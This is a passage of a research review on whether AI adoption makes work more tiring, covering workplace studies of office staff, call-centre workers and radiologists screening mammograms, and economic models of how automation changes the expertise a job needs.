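If extra tasks are as easy as the ones AI took over, they only bring the total load back to where it started. The day becomes more tiring than it was before AI if the new tasks are harder, if people do several at once, or if the work spreads into breaks and evenings.

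### Wider jobs and fewer breaks

All three happened at a US technology company of about 200 people, according to the Harvard Business Review article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026). From April to December 2025, the two University of California, Berkeley, researchers studied how the staff used generative AI. They observed work two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not make anyone use them.

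*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work* describes three changes, one of which is that jobs became broader. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers did engineering work. Some of this work might once have justified hiring another person. It also gave engineers more to do, because they had to review what their colleagues had produced with AI, coach them and finish their incomplete code. Engineers gave much of this help in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk.

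People also worked during pauses in the day. They prompted AI at lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded, and some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to a chatbot hardly felt like work, and some people realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them as much, as one would expect from the recovery theory.

Finally, people worked on more things at once. They ran several agents in parallel, revived tasks they had long put off, or wrote code by hand while AI produced another version. They then had to keep switching between these tasks and checking the AI's output.

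People sped up without being ordered to. As they saw colleagues working faster, that pace came to seem normal, and they relied more on AI to keep up, which let them attempt still more. One engineer had expected to save time and work less, but found that "you just work the same amount or even more".

In an interview with Laura Counts for the university's business school, Ye said the most surprising finding was a contrast in how people talked about AI. They spoke of momentum and of being able to do more when they described prompting and experimenting, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A survey about whether people enjoy using AI could therefore miss the strain. BCG's finding that satisfaction and cognitive load both rose among AI users may partly reflect the same contrast.

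The study is good evidence of how work can expand without pressure from managers, but weak evidence of how often it does. Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI to compare with, so they cannot rule out that a growing business or a tight deadline made everyone busier in 2025. Their article describes what "many" or "some" workers experienced without giving numbers, and it includes no measurements of hours or fatigue. Their warning that the extra work can lead to burnout is a prediction, and their advice that companies agree on norms for using AI, including when to stop, is untested. They call the study in-progress research, and no full paper seems to have appeared yet.

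A much larger survey suggests that most chatbot users had not noticed their jobs growing, at least by late 2024. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, including accountants, lawyers, teachers and software developers. Where employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users said chatbots had created new workloads for them. About 5% of users were doing more of the same tasks and 8% had entirely new ones. The share with new tasks rose to about 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots or offered training.

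About 35% of the new AI-related work was checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot for work, 10% said AI had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Like the engineers who had to correct their colleagues' code, these teachers had extra work because AI had saved someone else time.

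A more recent survey, commissioned by the time-tracking company Hubstaff in October 2026, gives a higher figure. It polled 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs, and 46% of the AI users said they were expected to handle more after they started using AI, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). Expectations may have risen since 2024, but the two surveys also asked different questions, and workers can feel that their boss expects more without being able to name a new task.

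### Where the saved time goes

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other job tasks. About 30% spent more time on the same tasks, for example by polishing a letter they had finished early, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some users did more than one of these things.

This does not necessarily show that work expands to fill the time available, because the "other tasks" may not be additional ones. A teacher who plans a lesson faster and uses the time to mark essays that were already waiting has not taken on anything new. The Hubstaff poll asked about additional tasks, and only 26% of AI users said they had spent saved time on them.

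It may also depend on the country or the workplace. In the Korean survey described earlier, people spent much of the saved time on leisure at work. Korean workers may have been freer to keep quiet about finishing early, or Danish workers may have been less willing to admit to it.

### Are working weeks getting longer?

Jiang and colleagues make the strongest case that AI leads people to work longer hours. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people what they did the day before and record it in 15-minute intervals. Their main sample covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023. It excludes the technology sector because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than people who invent it.

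The researchers estimated each occupation's AI exposure over the whole period by using an OpenAI language model to score how closely each of the most-cited 1% of AI patents matched the occupation's tasks. To study the arrival of ChatGPT, they used other economists' estimate of how much generative AI could help with an occupation's tasks. In both cases they compared an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with one three-quarters of the way up.

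After ChatGPT appeared, weekly working time in the occupation more exposed to AI rose by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed one, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. Over the whole period from 2004, people in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours more per week. When the researchers looked only at changes within occupations as their exposure rose, the difference was 1.15 hours.

The lost leisure was mainly time spent on activities such as relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time hardly changed. If people recover better away from screens, as the researchers argue, losing these hours could matter more than losing the same amount of screen time. Working hours did not increase after ChatGPT's release in occupations where people already worked at least 45 hours a week. AI may have lengthened shorter working weeks without adding to the longest ones.

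The 3.75-hour figure is surprisingly large for a technology that was so new at the time. A survey cited in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that 24% of US workers had used generative AI at work by August 2024, after the diaries end. If the share of users in 2023 was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and only users worked longer, each user would have had to add 15 hours a week to raise the average by 3.75. Competition could also have lengthened the days of people who didn't use AI, but that effect would have had to appear within a year.

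The ChatGPT comparison covers only 2022 and 2023. It adjusts for changes that affected a whole industry or state, but something other than ChatGPT may have kept office workers busier in 2023 than people in less exposed jobs, which could explain part of the result. The long-run figures have little to do with chatbots, let alone agents. The influential patents behind them include Microsoft's auto-completion from 2002, Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell communication system.

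Press accounts also make the study's evidence sound more direct than it is. Emory Business, a magazine from Jiang's university, reports that people work 3.5 hours more a week when they move to a job with high AI exposure. But the survey includes each person only once, so the researchers could not follow anyone from one job to another.

The Danish study gives more direct evidence because it identifies who used AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and hours, then compared how users' and non-users' hours changed after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 they found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. By comparison, the American increase after ChatGPT was almost 11% of average working time. The Danish result held even for people who used chatbots every day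 and for those who had taken on new AI-related tasks.

Both studies could still be right. If AI made a whole occupation busier, users and non-users would both work longer, and the Danish comparison would miss the increase. The Danish hours also come from tax authority records, which may miss unpaid work in the evenings. But the Danish evidence is stronger on the narrower claim that people who use AI work longer than similar colleagues who don't, and it points to no effect.

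### Competition, monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations for longer hours. The first is that people work more when AI makes each hour more productive. Working time rose more in occupations where AI mostly helped people than in those where it mostly replaced their tasks, and hourly wages rose too. Some of the extra work may therefore be a reasonable choice by people who now earn more per hour.

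AI monitoring may also lengthen hours, because software that tracks staff makes it easier for an employer to reward or demand effort. Among employees whose jobs could be done from home, those more exposed to AI monitoring worked about 2.2 hours a week longer after the pandemic began than those less exposed. No such relationship appeared among self-employed people, who have no employer to watch them. On a claims team, for example, software that counts each handler's settlements could lengthen the working day even if nobody used an agent.

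Their third explanation is workers' weak bargaining power. Where employers had more trouble keeping skilled staff, the increase in hours associated with helpful AI was 2.9 hours a week smaller, a difference about as large as the average increase. Hours also rose less in some industries where companies faced little competition for customers, perhaps because those companies had more of the gain to share with workers. An insurer competing hard on price, by contrast, may have to pass most of its savings on to policyholders. In Emory Business, Jiang says that new technology reshuffles the job market, so that "you have to pedal extra hard to get ahead or maintain your position".

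None of these explanations depends on the remaining tasks being hard. They also suggest that the same AI tool could lengthen the working week at one employer and shorten it at another. Jiang expects the pressure to ease eventually and compares it to the effect of electric light, which let factory owners keep people working after dark until new laws shortened the working day.

### Email, meetings and computer activity

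Dillon and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem that busy people may be more likely to adopt AI. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to about half of 7,137 office workers, chosen at random. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then used software logs to see how both groups spent their time over six months.

| Hours per week | Before | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect of using it in at least half the weeks |
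|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

People answered about as many email conversations as before but spent less time on them. They did not write significantly more documents either, which Dillon and colleagues take as a sign that people had not taken on new responsibilities. Ranganathan and Ye saw nearly the opposite, with AI leading people to do more and to work during breaks and evenings.

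However, the logs covered only email, meetings and documents, so they would not show whether a designer had started to program. A worker could have spent the 1.3 hours on something outside these applications, and the researchers did not measure total working hours. The firms also had few Copilot licences, so the typical worker had only one close colleague with access. A manager is unlikely to raise the target for a whole team when only two members have the tool. The experiment therefore shows AI's effects before managers' expectations have had time to change.

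The benefit can disappear in meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), another report on the experiment, found about as many firms where Copilot significantly increased meeting time as where it reduced it. The report suggests that when AI note-taking improves meetings, some teams may move more work into them instead of meeting less.

More recently, ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, compared 10,584 people's activity in the 180 days before and after they started using AI (*AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*, 2026). Time spent on email rose by 104% and on chat by 145%, and no type of activity fell. The average workday in ActivTrak's wider data became shorter, but Fortune's *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reported the increases without mentioning this.

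That wider data covers 163,638 employees, 80% of whom use AI. Their average workday fell from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the before-and-after figures, where the smallest increase was 27%. If the average person's time on every activity had grown by at least that much, their workday would be well over an hour longer.

ActivTrak reports no comparison group for these increases. Someone might start using AI because a new project has just brought them more email, and in a before-and-after comparison the extra email would look like an effect of AI. Copilot reduced email time when firms assigned it at random, so the doubling probably has some other cause.

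In one comparison, ActivTrak found that AI users' daily focus time fell by 9%, while non-users' hardly changed. This is consistent with people juggling more tasks, though the two groups may have had different jobs. ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026) also reports that Saturday work rose from 3 hours 10 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes, presumably among people who worked that day. But by the company's own measure, the share of employees at risk of burnout fell by 22%, to 5%.

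Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes a later ActivTrak analysis of 9,140 knowledge workers. AI users had longer "workday spans", by up to 90 minutes according to the headline. If a span runs from a person's first activity to their last, someone who stops work at 6 p.m. and sends one prompt at 9 p.m. could add three hours to their span but only a minute of work.

### Measured time and perceived workload

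Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers learn about people's time. The kinds of extra work that Ranganathan and Ye describe would be invisible in some of the other sources:

| Source | Basis | Would it detect unpaid evening work? | Would it detect a prompt sent at lunch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and Ye | Observation and interviews | If people mention it | Yes |
| EconoTimes | Opinion poll | Only as a feeling of having more to do | Only as a feeling of having more to do |
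| Jiang and colleagues | Diaries of one day | Yes | Probably not, in 15-minute steps |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Official records for hours, survey for tasks | Probably not | No |
| Dillon and colleagues | Software logs | Email only | No |
| ActivTrak | Computer activity | On a monitored computer | On a monitored computer |

A Danish accountant could work the same recorded hours as before and still have a more tiring day, with more tasks in each hour and shorter breaks. Such work intensification would fit both the interviews in California and the records in Denmark. This remains a guess, because none of these studies measured how intensely people worked and how tired they were at the end of the day.

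The timing of the studies adds to the uncertainty, because the American diaries end in 2023 and the Copilot experiment and the Danish records end in late 2024, before many people supervised agents. Someone who can start six tasks with six short instructions has far more opportunity to take on extra work than someone with a tool that summarises email. The evidence so far from the period when agents spread comes mainly from one technology company, opinion polls and a firm that sells monitoring software.

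## What happened where machines took the easy cases first?

In call centres and breast cancer screening, software already sorts cases by difficulty before a person deals with them, so both give fairly direct evidence of what work remains once the easy cases are removed. Call-centre workers report fewer but longer calls and angrier callers, and most respondents in one South Korean survey say their working conditions have got worse. Radiologists who use AI read far fewer mammograms, and the ones they read are slightly harder on average. Researchers have counted the readings and sometimes timed them, but have rarely asked how tired the radiologists are.

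### How a chatbot changes the calls that people answer

Suppose 100 people contact an insurer, 60 with a simple question and 40 with a disputed claim. A chatbot answers 50 of the simple questions and fails on the other 10. The staff then deal with 50 people instead of 100, and 80% of them have a disputed claim, up from 40%. All 50 have also just tried a chatbot that did not help them.

The staff's work gets harder because the questions are more difficult and the callers are already annoyed. A better chatbot would annoy fewer people, but it would also answer the last 10 simple questions and leave the staff with only disputed claims.

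Much of the annoyance comes from the handover. According to *Customer Service Operations* (2026), customers transferred from a chatbot often have to start again with a human. In The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like*, an employee of South Korea's tax service says she can't tell from the chat history what the caller wanted, so she asks from the beginning, which makes the caller angry.

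Automation also creates new calls, some of them easy. BizHankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* describes a car insurer whose AI phones customers about three times to check the details of an accident. People who miss those calls often ring the call centre, and others ring to ask whether their report went through. A claims handler could answer either kind of query in a minute, but might first have to calm the customer down.

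*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites research in which voice-based AI reduced complaints, but failures to recognise speech led to more complaints and more requests for a human.

### South Korea's call centres

The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between September and November 2025. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that 63.1% had received customer complaints about AI systems. Average daily complaints on any subject rose from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards. About 61% of workers said their conditions had got worse, and only 1.5% said management had consulted workers about introducing AI.

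The same survey found that workers took fewer calls a day but that each lasted longer, according to The Korea Times. A consultant at Hana Bank told the newspaper that she used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130, each two to three times as long. Taken literally, these figures would mean that her time on the phone rose by at least 20%, which would be hard to fit into an already full shift. But even if her total time stayed the same, each call would be 60% longer at 125 calls a day than at 200. If calls fell by as much for the workers surveyed, complaints per call nearly doubled.

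Work after calls also grew. The headline of Lee's article quotes workers who spend an extra hour on it after their shifts, though the article doesn't give an average.

The survey was small and run by a union. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on the 63.1% would be about seven percentage points. Some respondents worked at call centres without AI, and the comparison with earlier conditions may depend on memory. Customers were irritated in 58.5% of the AI-related complaints and angry in 34.6%, which suggests that the work is emotionally demanding but doesn't measure workers' exhaustion.

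Workers' accounts suggest that callers' anger at the AI is a large part of the problem. One credit card company employee estimates that about a quarter of her calls now begin with a complaint about the automated system. Some callers also choose the lost-card option because it gets them to a person quickly, then raise their real problem, so the menu sorts calls less accurately than its designers intended.

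The Hana Bank consultant added that managers see only that each person takes fewer calls, and so decide they need fewer people. If they then cut staff, the remaining workers spend the freed time on hard calls, as in the most tiring version of the invented working day described earlier. BizHankook reports that the Korea Student Aid Foundation, a public body, planned to cut its call-centre staff from 199 to 148 after introducing AI.

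### Stress before the chatbots

Call-centre work was already very stressful before today's AI. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports a late-2017 survey of about 2,100 members of an American union. 87% reported high or very high stress at their call centre, and more than half had at some point been given a prescription for a stress- or anxiety-related condition. The response rate was only about 5%, so people with strong feelings about their job may be overrepresented.

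These results are a baseline for O'Brady's recent comments on AI. In an interview with Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*, he says that AI does the simple work and leaves staff mostly with complicated calls that make customers angry. He also says that many workers are on medication and that stress leave has increased. Given the 2017 figures, widespread medication is weak evidence that AI is harming workers. The increase in stress leave would be stronger evidence if it began when employers introduced AI, but he gives no numbers or dates.

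The 2017 survey also helps to distinguish the stress of difficult questions from the stress of angry customers. Close to 60% of workers with very high stress often received calls that their training had not prepared them for, compared with 36% of those with low stress. The gap was wider for customer abuse, which 73% of the highly stressed group and 27% of the low-stress group experienced often. Stressed workers may remember abuse more readily, so these correlations can't show that abuse causes more stress than difficult questions do. But they fit the Korean accounts, in which callers' anger was at least as hard to deal with as their questions.

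Easy calls may also have been tiring. Doellgast and O'Brady cite earlier research in which call-centre workers who found their job repetitive were more emotionally exhausted. They also found that about a third of workers reported very high stress at the two companies with the least stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The company with the lowest stress gave its staff more training and relied less on discipline.

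Union agreements mostly deal with these conditions rather than with how hard the calls are. O'Brady describes agreements that limit monitoring or stop managers from using performance data to discipline people. One bans using keyword searches to track calls. Such clauses might let a handler spend an hour on a disputed claim without fear of punishment, though they would not make the claim simpler.

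### An experiment at Alibaba

The closest thing to a controlled test is an experiment at Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's shopping platform, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to work with an AI agent. The agent handled standard chats while the worker supervised, taking over if the software raised an alarm or the worker saw a problem. These workers still handled all non-standard chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

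Chats became shorter on average, but customers gave much lower ratings to those the AI agent could handle. When the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve, human takeovers preserved service quality. Takeovers worked less well when the software alerted workers that a customer was already upset. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and did less to find information or suggest solutions. Takeovers started by workers went better, apparently because the workers stepped in before the customer became too frustrated.

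Workers may have put in less effort because angry customers exhausted them, or because they judged that little could save the conversation. Wang and colleagues used personnel records, chat transcripts and activity logs, which show what workers did but not how tired they were.

The remaining tasks in this case were the non-standard chats. Workers with the agent left these chats less often to deal with something else and spent less time away from them, which is not what the popular claim might suggest. The agent seems to have let people concentrate on one difficult conversation at a time, whereas constant switching was one of the things that tired developers who supervised several agents. Pay may also have contributed, since the quality bonus apparently applied to non-standard chats, while pay for the agent's chats depended only on their number.

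However, the agent could take on fewer than 10% of all chats, so more than 90% were already non-standard before it was introduced. It removed only a few easy cases from a busy day, and the experiment lasted only 17 days. The results therefore can't show how people feel after a year with almost no easy cases.

### Helping with a case or taking it away

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a well-known study of customer support, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined an AI assistant that suggested replies to staff during their chats rather than taking the easy cases itself. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, productivity rose, especially among less experienced workers. Customers also treated the staff better.

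Workers with the assistant still had simple questions between the difficult ones, and got suggestions for both. Customers reached a person without first going through a chatbot that couldn't help them. With a filter, the simple questions disappear, the difficult ones come without help, and some customers arrive angry. The study is therefore good evidence for giving staff an assistant, but it doesn't show that filtering their cases is harmless. If a company does both, the assistant might offset some of the strain that the filter causes.

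AI assistants can create new work. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 people at a Chinese power company's call centre. Live transcripts helped them remember addresses and follow customers who spoke quickly, and let one worker keep serving a customer after a headset stopped playing sound. But the AI's drafts of call records needed so much trimming that one person thought typing them from scratch might have been faster. Qin and colleagues could not say whether the overall psychological burden had risen or fallen.

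### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Radiologists don't face hostility from patients while reading mammograms, so screening makes it easier to see the effect of difficulty alone. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each woman's images, nearly all of which are normal. AI can estimate the risk of cancer in each examination, and that estimate can be used to decide which examinations need two readers.

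Sweden's MASAI trial tested this with about 106,000 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in the images with higher scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the effect on workload:

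| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings on difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings per consensus meeting | 30 | 56 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Readings fell by 44%, while the number of difficult cases that went to a meeting of two radiologists hardly changed. Meetings therefore became almost twice as common relative to readings. This fits the popular claim that the easy work shrinks while the hard work stays.

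But radiologists still read every normal mammogram, once instead of twice, so hard cases didn't fill their day. High-risk examinations made up about 7% of the AI group and, because two people read each of them, about 13% of the initial readings. The other 87% or so were nearly all readings of images the AI had scored as low or intermediate risk.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which suggest that radiologists did not miss more cancers when they did fewer readings. Among women screened with AI, 1.55 per 1,000 developed a cancer that screening had not found, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not appreciably worse.

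### How long the harder cases take

Counting readings gives a ten-second glance the same weight as a ten-minute search. German researchers also measured time in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 119 radiologists who could choose whether to use AI for each examination. The AI labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

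The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds for those without a label and 99 seconds for those in the highly suspicious group. The label may have made people read faster, so the times don't show exactly how easy the images were. The researchers could not time readings without AI for comparison.

Radiologists in this study still read the normal examinations, but average reading times allow a rough estimate of what would happen if they stopped. These averages are higher than the medians because a few readings took very long. In the AI group, the 59% of examinations with a normal label took an average of 39 seconds, and the rest averaged 67 seconds. If radiologists skipped the normal ones, total reading time would fall by about 46%, and the average examination would take a third longer. The workday would be shorter unless the employer filled the saved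 time with more mammograms, but the average case would be more demanding.

Removing normal images might also make reading less monotonous. In the AI group, about 6 examinations per 1,000 led to a cancer diagnosis. Without those labelled normal, the figure would be about 16. According to the research on vigilance, part of the strain comes from watching for something that hardly ever appears, so the change could make reading less tiring in one way even as it made the average case harder.

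Other ways of using AI add difficult work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past screening records to estimate what would happen if AI replaced one of the two readers. Ordinary readings would fall by 46%, but readings to settle disagreements would rise by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. The paper's totals imply that settling a disagreement takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that basis, disagreements would grow from 13% of radiologists' reading time to 32%, and total reading time would fall by only 32%.

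Cases that AI flags are not always hard, however. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI flagged 1,345 examinations for a senior reader to look at again. About 90% of them took no longer than a routine reading, and the readers often dismissed the AI's suspicion after looking at the woman's earlier images. Only 11 of the 1,345 turned out to involve cancer.

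AI that assists with every image can save more time on easy cases than on hard ones. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI saved radiologists an average of 18 seconds on each mammogram without cancer and 11 seconds on each one with it. The radiologists still read all the easy cases, but they spent a larger share of their time on the hard ones.

Screening is a small part of the job for most breast radiologists. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that it takes up 9% of their working time in Norway. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 19 minutes of an average seven-hour day. If AI also led radiologists to call back 5.5% of women for further tests instead of 3.2%, the extra appointments would take more time than the AI saved. Radiologists would then spend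 less time on images that take a few seconds each and more time with worried patients, in appointments that average about an hour.

### Burnout among radiologists

The most widely cited evidence that AI tires radiologists is *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists conducted between May and October 2023. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, 40.9% of regular AI users had burnout, compared with 38.6% of the others. Most of the gap came from emotional exhaustion. The odds of burnout were higher still among those who used AI consistently, and the link between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists who were less accepting of AI.

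The difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, and AI may not have caused it. Before adjustment, AI users read a median of 131 images a day and the others 100. After adjustment, the medians were 120 and 112, so AI users still had slightly more work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burnout might lead radiologists to adopt AI, rather than the reverse.

A later review, *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026), casts more doubt on the link. It describes another Chinese study, in which Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals and found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. These radiologists may have got used to AI, or those it exhausted may have stopped using it. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence is too limited and contradictory to show whether AI helps.

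The two radiologists, both experienced, also argue that normal images help radiologists remember what healthy anatomy looks like, and that reading only highly complex scans all day "may cause stress". They cite no measurements for this. Neither Chinese survey tested it, since both asked about using AI, not about whether AI had taken normal images away.

### Which parts of the claim researchers measured

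To test the claim fully, a study would have to show that people's cases became harder, that each took more time or effort, and that the people became more tired as a result. None of the main studies covers all three:

| Source | Harder mix of cases | Time per case | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and The Korea Times | Workers' accounts | Longer, according to workers | Workers' opinion of their conditions |
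| Wang and colleagues | Yes, but AI took fewer than 10% of chats | Measured from logs | Not measured |
| Hernström and colleagues | Slightly harder, calculated from readings | Not reported | Not reported |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Only in a hypothetical scenario | Measured, with AI only | Not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Burnout questionnaire |

The Swedish trial could easily have measured fatigue. Before each reading session, its 16 radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read the AI-sorted mammograms or the ordinary ones. If they had also rated their tiredness after each session, the trial would have compared the same people's fatigue with and without the sorting, at least for a slightly harder mix of cases.

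## Do the remaining tasks need higher qualifications?

The remaining tasks sometimes need higher qualifications. A job comes to need more expertise when it loses its easier tasks and less when it loses its harder ones, and computers had both effects on American jobs between 1980 and 2018. Early evidence on AI is also mixed. Even where the remaining tasks do need more expertise, the people already doing the job don't necessarily earn more.

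The idea that technology makes jobs less skilled is closely associated with Harry Braverman, an American Marxist and former coppersmith. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that managers use technology to separate the planning of work from its execution. They split a skilled job into simple pieces, pay low wages for most of them, and take over the knowledge of how the whole job works. In an insurance company, a few specialists might write the rules an AI agent uses to settle claims, while newly hired staff approve the payments.

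The opposing view is that automation upgrades jobs, because machines take over routine work and people move to problems that need judgement and training. A claims handler, for example, would keep only the disputed claims.

In the past, automation has sometimes left people with tasks that need less skill and sometimes with tasks that need more. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) points out that the Industrial Revolution destroyed the value of many crafts that took decades to master, and left people with simple, gruelling factory work. More recently, accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left accounting clerks with complex reconciliation and problem-solving.

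### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains these opposite outcomes with an economic model in which workers can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it. Everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest ones can enter. Once a machine does a task, workers no longer need the expertise for it.

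Suppose a claims handler has five tasks, with invented expertise scores of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8:

| What the agent takes over | Scores of the remaining tasks | Average | Hardest remaining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 4 | 8 |
| The three easiest tasks | 6, 8 | 7 | 8 |
| The two hardest tasks | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the agent takes the two hardest tasks, anyone with a level of 3 can do the job. More people enter, so employment rises and pay falls. If the agent takes the three easiest, the handler spends the whole day on expert work. Autor and Thompson predict that pay rises in this case because the handler gets more of the scarce work done. They also predict that employment falls relative to other occupations because fewer people qualify.

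But the hardest task scores 8 both before and after the agent takes over the easy ones. If every handler already had to do that task, the job has not become harder to enter. The entry requirement rises only if the employer used to hire people who could handle only simple claims, such as trainees.

The model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) is consistent with this point. In it, pay depends on a job's most expert task, as long as the market price of expertise stays the same. Automation can also preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. In that case, the handler's job would survive with the same requirements, and the trainee's would disappear.

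Taxi driving is a job in which a machine took over the expert task. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson explains that drivers once needed a deep knowledge of local streets, which satellite navigation made unnecessary. The result was "lower wages, but many more drivers". Driving through heavy traffic presumably remained as tiring as before, so a job can require less expertise without becoming less tiring.

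### What happened to American jobs

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay or schooling, so they used the vocabulary of official task descriptions. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in general reading and appears mostly in one subject, such as "conduit" in a description of an electrician's work. They took the word frequencies from a guide based on 6,333 texts, from primary school to college level, and averaged the scores for each task and then for each occupation.

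This simple method works surprisingly well. In 2018, occupations whose expertise score was one standard deviation higher paid about 31 log points more (roughly 36%), and much of the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for education. But the method can score work too low when people describe it in plain words. Managers' tasks, such as "prepare plans", get low scores, and dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much an hour. Telling a bereaved customer that the policy will not pay would probably score low too, however hard it is to do well.

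The researchers then compared the tasks listed for 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, and used a language model to judge which tasks had disappeared, stayed or been new. Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed:

| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the less expert ones | Mostly the more expert ones |
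| Average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |
| Number of workers | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

The same pattern appeared across the 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with 18% higher pay, and an increase of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% lower employment over a decade. Occupations that gained tasks, however, tended to gain both pay and workers.

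These effects are large per unit of expertise, but average expertise requirements rose by only about 0.008 standard deviations per decade. Over 38 years that adds up to 0.03, which the researchers estimate would raise pay by about 0.5%. Clerical and administrative work had the largest increase of any broad group, at about 0.03 per decade. On its own, the change in expertise accounted for only 3% to 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

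Another test comes closer to showing cause and effect. Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, so Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative pay rose in occupations where they predicted more expertise and fell where they predicted less. The occupations split almost evenly between the two groups, so neither Braverman's view nor the optimists' holds for occupations in general.

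The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test with routine tasks, the predicted fall in employment became clear only after the researchers left out four occupations that had collapsed, including telephone operators. They also accept that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because companies did not need more bookkeeping, rather than because fewer people were qualified to do it.

### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

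A task can become more valuable without requiring more expertise. The usual model for this is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, the economist Michael Kremer used the idea in 1993 to describe production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. In 2015, Autor applied it to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

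Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a limited amount of working time. Output *Y* is the product of the quality *q* of each task:

*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

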